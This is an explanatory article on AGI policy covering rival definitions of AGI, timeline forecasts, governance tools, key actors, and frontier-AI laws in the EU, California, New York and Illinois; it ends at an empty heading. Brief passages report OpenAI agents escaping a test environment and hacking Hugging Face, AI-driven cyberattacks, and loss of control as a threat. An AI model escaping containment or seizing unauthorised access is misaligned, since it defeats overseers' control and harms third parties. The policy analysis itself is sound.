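# From when AGI will arrive to how it should be managed: the competing aims of AI policy

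## The terms of the debate and who takes part

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though there is no settled definition. Some company heads say AGI already exists, but many researchers disagree. The policy debate is about which safeguards governments and developers should require, which countries and companies should lead, and how fast the technology should advance. In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and a no-regrets measure is a preparation worth making under any plausible timeline.

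*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, contains 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems. The choice of term matters in law because a statute's definitions determine who must obey it. Definitions can also go out of date. In the 1990s American officials restricted exports of "high-performance computers", set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and had to change it six times within a decade as computers got faster.

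### Rival definitions of AGI

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI. Its 2018 charter, quoted in Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this test requires looking at jobs and output. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The working definition in RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* is similar but covers only cognitive work.

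*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability, without reference to the economy, as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, to divide intelligence into ten equally weighted parts, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and auditory processing. Evaluators adapt tests designed for people, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

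Other people care most about whether AI can do AI research. The Chinese commentator Hu Zhe, in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), attributes a definition of this type to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "recursive AI", for a system that could carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input, and they think it might arrive before or after AGI. For example, a system might design its own successor and still lose marks on the cognitive test for a poor sense of rhythm, which falls under auditory processing.

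Whether GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine points out of ten for general knowledge, and zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience. It scored 57% overall, so it does not meet their definition. GPT-5 has a good claim to meet a looser definition with the same human yardstick, on which an AGI outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared families of definitions in this way, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim that AGI had arrived held up only under the looser, performance-based family. The result for the economic family was inconclusive because evidence that the systems were replacing workers was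 lacking. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the comparison still needs a second assessor.

Newer models have not ended the argument. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. ARC Prize, which builds AI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% through a minimal interface, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% through one that also preserved its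 hidden reasoning between steps. With the second interface, at its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the test environments are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed in Information Age, but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Safety rules can avoid the term by using capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended computer networks, at which extra safeguards apply. Evaluators can test for these abilities without deciding what general intelligence is.

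### Kinds of system and kinds of danger

Superintelligence, in the older technical sense, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People also disagree about whether it exists. Elon Musk wrote in November 2026 that it had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice.

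Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have written "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term means exactly what the statutory term "artificial intelligence" means. A federal "Super Intelligence" policy is therefore a policy on AI in general. The statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

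A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, and it loses that status as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run or modify the model, and the developer has no practical way to withdraw it. A lead is the number of months by which one country's or company's best models are ahead of a rival's. RAND Europe estimates that European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Followers can shorten a lead cheaply by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

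Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It ranges from an AI system writing code for human researchers to the "recursive AI" described by Hendrycks and colleagues, who think it could bring rapid gains in capability and potentially lead to superintelligence.

Two dangers, misuse and loss of control, dominate the debate. Misuse is harm that people intentionally cause by using AI as a tool. RAND Europe reports that attackers have already used current systems to run cyberattacks in which the AI did most of the work by itself, and it also sees potential for misuse in the design of biological weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot reliably detect, stop or reverse. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform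 where developers share models. That incident was limited, but people worry about a version of it that nobody could shut down.

The distinction affects policy because a safeguard against one danger may do little about the other. Checking customers' identities, for example, makes misuse harder, but it would not have helped at Hugging Face, where the agents were the developer's own.

### What governments can do

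*Advanced AI Governance*, a companion to the review of concepts, sorts proposals ranging from licensing regimes to new international institutions and permanent pauses. Most of these proposals use tools from a fairly short list.

- Testing before release lets officials or outside experts look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold a model back.
- Reporting duties oblige developers to tell a regulator about such things as large training runs, test results and accidents.
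- Audits bring in independent inspectors to check whether a company follows the law or its own published rules.
- Licensing bars a company from training or selling certain models until a regulator has given permission.
- Liability allows people whom an AI system has harmed to sue those responsible, which gives a developer a financial reason to take care.
- Export controls are legal limits on selling or giving foreigners access to chips, models or computing services.
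- Subsidies pay part of the cost of things a government wants more of, such as data centres, chip factories or safety research.
- Treaties commit several states to the same limits, and they depend on each state being able to check what the others do.

Some of these can be voluntary. On the day of the renaming order, the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Arnold & Porter warn that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed. Courts often judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have done, so a voluntary promise can affect a liability case.

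A single policy tool can also serve different aims. A government may restrict chip exports to protect its own lead or to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, and the written rules look much the same in both cases.

### The main actors

The frontier companies, which in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have the models, the computing power and most of the detailed knowledge of what the models can do. Nvidia supplies many of them with chips. These companies also have a stake in the debate. Caporal reports that 29 companies have mentioned AGI or superintelligence in American securities filings since January 2023; 14 presented it as an opportunity and six as a risk.

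In the United States the president and his appointees set export controls, direct federal agencies and negotiate with other governments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance has spoken in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Vance also sits on the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

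Only Congress can change federal statutes, including the legal definition of AI. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions are both in committee, and that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. State legislatures also pass AI laws, and local voters have some power through ballot measures on data centres. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 such measures in 2026, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Those passed mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks about frontier models.

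The European Union has an AI Office in Brussels and regulates AI through its AI Act, in which "general-purpose AI" is a central category. It is a large market but has little computing power. RAND Europe puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5%, against roughly 75% for the United States. Europe does have one chokepoint, the Dutch firm ASML, which is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in advanced chipmaking. The United Kingdom, outside the EU, hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and has built considerable technical expertise in its AI Security Institute.

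China's government wants the country to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is trying to build a supply chain that does not depend on foreign chips. Chinese developers have been catching up quickly, but Hu Zhe observes in Huxiu that they have had no part in writing the definitions used to judge whether AGI has arrived.

Testing institutes supply much of the evidence that other participants debate. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are private, such as ARC Prize. They usually need a company's cooperation to examine a model before its release. Campaigners include organisations that want frontier development to stop, groups that lobby for lighter rules, and residents who object to a nearby data centre.

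### Four positions

People who put safeguards first think the need to prevent misuse and loss of control should determine how anyone develops AI. People who put leadership first think the main aim is to stay ahead of rival states, especially China, and accept safeguards compatible with that aim. Advocates of slowing or stopping AI development want governments or companies to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow, a policy known as pacing, or to halt that growth. Those who see AI as an ordinary technology expect it to change society gradually and think existing institutions, once adapted, can deal with most of its harms.

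Many people hold more than one of these views. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes two men who spoke at the White House on the day of the accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "we can win safely", which combines leadership with safeguards. Clayton described a consensus that American leadership in AI mattered most for national security. The Sanders and Casar bill instead combines safeguards with a pause, which would last until a system of safety reviews was in place. A legislator could therefore vote for it either to slow AI down or to get the safeguards built.

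## Why policy moved from predicting AGI to managing it

All four positions are about what to do with advanced AI. For years, much of the argument had been about when it would arrive. Since 2023, governments have mostly acted without settling when that will be, and the aim of their policies has shifted from safety towards competition.

### From Bletchley to Paris

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Neither document relied on a forecast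 of AGI. The order's notification rule applied above a threshold of computing power, which a company can estimate before training begins, and the declaration covered "frontier AI", a category that changes as the technology advances. In the same week Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

Political support for this approach weakened in early 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, the day he took office. At the AI Action Summit in Paris the next month, Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, thought the biggest risk could be missing out. According to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, European leaders and several other chief executives expressed similar views. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the summit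 a missed opportunity to take major risks seriously, and Amodei also wanted more urgency.

Three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but now as a matter of national security and technical standards. The American centre also took on assessing foreign rivals' systems.

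Researchers at the companies were still working on the older concerns. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on AGI safety. The paper covers misuse, systems acting against their developers' intentions, accidents, and harm from many AI agents interacting, and it treats AGI by 2030 as plausible. Shane Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, told Axios that "safety" had become a bad word in some political circles but not among researchers. He also said that governments should regulate such a powerful technology.

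### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

AGI remained part of policy despite competition, because officials who worry about a rival also worry about what the rival might build. In December 2025 Congress wrote the term into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it.

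The committee's main task is to write a policy for adopting and controlling AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI. Members must also assess what adversaries are doing, consider how people could override an AI system used in military command, and estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the department will need.

The section mentions AGI four times but never defines it. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), an earlier bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with nearly the same members and the same deadlines. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". When negotiators published the compromise text in December, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial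 general intelligence* (2025) explained the term with IBM's definition, under which a system must match or exceed people "across any task". A model that fails badly at one skill could be AGI under the Rounds bill but not under IBM's definition.

The missing definition probably does little harm to a planning committee. No company's duties depend on whether a system is AGI, and the committee can study systems more advanced than today's without agreeing on a name for them. The omission would matter more if Congress copied the wording into a law that restricted developers.

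The rest of the drafting also moved away from treating AGI as a single event. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI and suggested ways to pay for it, including loans and purchase commitments. The enacted section drops these financing methods, adds safeguards against misuse, and calls for forecasts "across multiple time horizons". The committee can therefore plan for both an early and a late arrival.

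The committee may not do much planning of either kind. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the department had set up the committee or that it had met, although the law does not require the department to announce either. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It must meet at least once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy principals may delegate the work to junior officials, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard disagreements. Senator Jim Banks asked the department in March for a briefing on its plans. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

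A law can assume a certain pace of progress even if it contains no forecast. Another section of the same act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Companies will release many new frontier models in that time. The definition of a major system also excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

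### Forecasts that disagree and keep moving

Officials who wanted to plan around an arrival date would have to choose among forecasts that are decades apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. In July 2026, the AGI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had forecasts of August 2028 for one version of general AI and October 2032 for another.

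People who write policy have their own estimates. RAND Europe chose a range of ten years and called it one plausible scenario. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, guessed in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that what he calls transformative AI will first appear between 2029 and 2035, though a much later date would not surprise him at all.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
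|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a conversation test, does well in school mathematics and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
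| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| RAND Europe | AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| Hyperdimensional | AI that pursues goals over long periods and learns from experience | 2029 to 2035 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the middle column. A system could meet the weaker Metaculus definition in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant for another 20 years, and both forecasts would be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of it falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%.

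Some forecasters extrapolate from a rate of progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, which is six- to eightfold growth a year. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster must also decide how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as AGI and whether the trend will last, and people disagree about both.

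The estimates also change as new systems appear. Anyone who had based a ten-year plan on one would have had to keep revising it, much as American officials kept revising their definition of a high-performance computer.

### Whether AGI would be a recognisable event

The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone, because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the bomb had immediate effects on the war. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI would be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. If so, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give governments no reason to act.

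They find a problem with each of three ways of defining AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by its effects on work, but those effects depend on what people allow AI to do. An AI system cannot do a medical researcher's whole job, for example, unless society lets it run experiments on patients. A laboratory test therefore cannot show whether a system meets the definition, and officials would find out only after AI had spread through the economy. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which nobody knows how to observe directly. Definitions based on benchmark scores are easier to apply, but developers can train for the benchmark without making the system useful.

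Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people let it do. A model might be able to run a company's accounts, but it has no power over the money until somebody gives it access to the bank account. They think people can keep limiting that access however capable AI becomes, so they don't expect control to suddenly become impossible. They argue more broadly that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, because it takes time to develop useful products, train workers and reorganise companies.

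Later events support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about recognition better than their argument about power. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Brockman and Huang spoke of AGI, while ARC Prize, which had run the tests, declined to use the word. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected this kind of dispute. In the Hugging Face attack, however, OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them. A system that is good enough at hacking can turn its capability into power without anybody's permission.

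Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible and could cause sudden jumps, and they want early warning systems for it. AI might reach that stage well before or after it meets a definition of AGI, so these systems would have to directly measure how much AI research AI is doing.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, treats AGI as a turning point. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he expects the critical decisions to come after companies have deployed human-level AI widely but before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects that by then the public will care much more and experts will know more about the systems, so he would leave detailed superintelligence policy until that time. Meanwhile, he would prepare for lost jobs, widen other countries' access to AI and improve governments' understanding of it, because a society in turmoil will make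 bad decisions. His plan is tied to an event rather than a year. It requires a gap between AGI and superintelligence, and Leicht accepts that his argument does not suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion.

### How short the long forecasts became

In April 2025 Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, published a post titled *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Sceptics now often say that AGI is ten or twenty years away. One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, used that range (about 2034 to 2044) in December 2024, when he predicted that people would one day laugh at the idea that OpenAI's o3 model was close to AGI.

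Twenty years is not a long time for a law to remain in force. Ball expects the vast majority of today's statutes to be in force in 2030, and many will last much longer. A law passed now may therefore still apply when AGI arrives, even if the sceptics are right. Institutions also need years to hire specialists and learn how to test the technology. On this view, a government should begin preparing whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2040, although the date affects how urgent the work is.

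Unlike the objection that AGI may not be a single event, this argument depends on a forecast. It weakens if expected dates move further away, and the Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 are already later than Marcus's range. But those medians are based on a more demanding definition, so the systems other forecasters have in mind may arrive sooner.

RAND Europe responds cautiously to its own range of estimates for when AGI will arrive. It wants the President of the European Commission to appoint a senior figure to write an AGI preparedness report within months, modelled on the Draghi report on the EU's competitiveness. Little money would be wasted on the report if AGI arrives late.

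Some authors still rely on a deadline. *Before AGI arrives* (Sucha, 2025) argues that democracies have only until about 2030 to bring AI under effective governance, and that failure risks permanent loss of democratic power. It proposes, among other measures, €5 billion a year of public investment and new forms of international coordination. These could be worthwhile even if AGI took until 2045. But the 2030 deadline would then have proved wrong, and a government that had accepted the proposals only because of it might abandon them.

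### The Capitol roundtable and its no-regrets list

On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting on AGI in the US Capitol with about 80 people from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society. Two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, took part. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes the meeting, which followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may report what others said but not who said it.

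Speakers disagreed about when AGI would arrive and what it was. Several thought past forecasts were too unreliable to base policy on, but noted that experts kept shortening their estimates. Most agreed that the uncertainty was a reason to plan early, since the risks could appear quickly once systems became more autonomous. They preferred to define advanced AI by its abilities. One speaker described millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another "deception machines" that would leave governments unsure what was true, and a third a system that could "automate the process of automation". Officials could watch the supply of chips under the first description, the spread of false information under the second, and the speed of AI research under the third.

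Participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission had recommended in 2024. The wartime project was secret and under central government control, while private companies in several countries develop AI, much of it in the open. The Federation of American Scientists drew up six options for what government could do instead:

- Define advanced AI by abilities such as automating much of research and development or working alone for long periods, and agree on signs that a system is getting close.
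- Give government agencies the means to test advanced systems themselves, and set standards for high-risk uses.
- Run war games and write contingency plans for misuse, loss of control and military escalation.
- Set up secure channels through which companies can report incidents and worrying behaviour without fear of unclear or punitive responses.
- Create a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence and planning without directing AI development.
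- Work more closely with allies, especially those in the chip supply chain, and consult them before taking major action that affects it.

The federation presents these as options for discussion, and no participant necessarily endorsed them. The agreement at the meeting is also hard to interpret, because the federation does not say how many participants supported each position. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the event and the report, had called for a pause on the largest AI experiments in 2023, and people who think AGI is too distant to deserve attention had less reason to attend.

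The options have a stronger basis than the consensus. Officials who can test AI systems would be useful for checking today's products, and contingency plans for an AI-assisted cyberattack would be useful even without AGI. The options still require money and specialists' time, so a government would have to decide how much of each to fund. The six options leave out the most divisive measures, such as stopping a company from training a model or making it delay a release.

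Critics made a similar complaint about the AI Action Plan, calling it a "no regrets" document that avoided hard choices. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that avoiding such trade-offs is sensible for now because nobody yet knows what problems transformative AI would bring. A reader commented beneath the post that waiting also carries a risk, because AI politics may become more polarised and make good policies harder to pass later.

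### When the date still matters

Whether a measure is worth taking under any timeline depends on its cost and on when it works. In the following example, the numbers are only illustrative. Forecaster A expects AGI soon, and forecaster B thinks it will probably take more than ten years. The government is considering two measures.

A safety programme costs 1 and takes three years to build. It then averts a loss of 20 if AGI arrives in years 4 to 10, but does nothing about an earlier arrival. A one-year halt to frontier development costs 5 and averts the same loss, but only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in that year. The expected benefit of each measure is the loss multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives while the measure works.

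| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within one year | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of arrival within three years | 60% | 5% |
| Further chance of arrival in years 4 to 10 | 30% | 35% |
| Expected benefit of the programme, which costs 1 | 20 × 0.30 = 6 | 20 × 0.35 = 7 |
| Expected benefit of the halt, which costs 5 | 20 × 0.30 = 6 | 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 |

Both forecasters should support the programme even if they never settle their disagreement, because it is worth its cost to anyone who thinks AGI has more than a 5% chance of arriving in years 4 to 10. B values it slightly more, because A thinks AGI will probably arrive before the programme is ready.

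A and B should disagree about the halt, even though they agree about how bad the loss would be and how well the halt would work. The halt is worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives that year is above 25%, and A puts the chance just above that level while B puts it far below. Whether a costly, temporary measure is justified therefore still depends on when AGI is expected to arrive.

Forecasts also affect how much to spend on finishing sooner. Suppose the government could finish the safety programme in one year instead of three. It would then cover AGI arriving in year 2 or 3, to which A gives a 30% chance and B gives 3%. Both can support the programme as a no-regrets measure, but A should pay up to 6 more for the faster version and B no more than 0.6.

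If the halt averted a loss of 250, even B's 2% chance would be enough to cover the cost of 5. Some people who doubt that AGI is close still support calls to slow down for this reason. They think the loss could include human extinction, so even a small chance that AGI arrives soon matters a great deal. Their opponents can reply that a halt might cost much more than 5, for instance if a rival country used the year to catch up.

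Governments can sometimes avoid betting on a date by deciding in advance what evidence would change their policy. Ball took this approach to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety. He opposed it because he thought the models of the time could not reason well enough to pose a near-term catastrophic risk, but he publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. OpenAI then released o1, a model that could reflect on its work and correct mistakes. After a few weeks, Ball decided that o1 had the reasoning ability he had said would make him reconsider, and a year later he supported a successor bill, SB 53.

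This approach still takes time, because someone has to notice the new ability and legislators then have to pass a law. If that takes a year, B can accept the delay, but A thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive before the law passes.

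## The case for safeguards first

Ball's approach leaves a gap between when a model gains a dangerous ability and when a new law takes effect. People who put safeguards first want to close that gap by passing the law in advance and letting test results trigger its requirements.

### Why act before an accident

Some harms are irreversible. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and compensation cannot bring back people killed by an engineered disease. According to the Federation of American Scientists, speakers at the Capitol roundtable had a similar worry about AI systems that pursue goals for long periods with little supervision, which might fail through a long run of harmful behaviour instead of a single error. Trial and error works for most products because society survives the errors, but supporters of safeguards first doubt that it would survive every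 error with AI.

Developers also don't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model three months early, but doing so adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice what the company would earn. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Releasing early therefore has an expected gain of $400 million for the company, even if courts would make it pay everything it has. These numbers are illustrative, and a full calculation would include the benefits to customers, which could justify an early release, but the company would still have too little reason to be careful.

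Rules may also be less disruptive if they are adopted before an accident. A developer that knows the requirements can schedule tests during training and build monitoring into its systems. After a disaster, it might have to withdraw products that hospitals and banks already depend on, while legislators write new rules in a hurry. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that the opportunity to set standards shrinks as deployment speeds up. It also warns that governments may cooperate seriously only after severe incidents force them to. However, regulators learn from an accident what to guard against, and rules written beforehand may address the wrong danger.

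### How a threshold rule works

Suppose the dangerous ability is breaking into computer networks. A regulator or the developer first has to define it precisely enough to test. The definition might be that the model, without human help, gets into a simulated network with ordinary commercial defences in at least 10% of attempts.

Testers then try the model on the simulated network before release. They may switch off the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, because a criminal might get around them. If the model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 100, the company can release it under its ordinary rules, but if it succeeds in 25, the company must add safeguards. It might have to check customers' identities, protect the model's parameters from theft, monitor how its own staff and systems use the model, or delay the release until it has done all of this.

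The company reports the result and its safeguards to the regulator and publishes a summary. If it skips the test, hides the result or releases the model without the safeguards, it pays a fine.

A rule like this doesn't depend on a forecast, because companies must add the safeguards only when the ability appears. If it never does, they pay only for the tests.

Existing laws combine such tests with a threshold of computing power. Developers above the threshold must run the tests, and the results determine which safeguards they need.

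### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models as well.

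These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

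The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine its provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Many providers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

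The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about security, independent evaluations and post-release monitoring, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the models itself, and fines can follow.

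A request for information is a mild use of these powers, and stronger measures could strain diplomatic relations. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

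### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed very similar laws. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place most duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

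| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
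| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The laws focus on "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

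California leaves the first steps of the threshold rule to the developer. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, tests for them and applies safeguards. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises little is less likely to break the law than one that promises a lot. The maximum fine is also only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

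California legislators made the frameworks compulsory, even though the major developers already published them, because they found that the voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. The law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers, although most of this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical incidents.

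Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other apart from the audit fee, which cannot depend on the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

### Evidence on misuse

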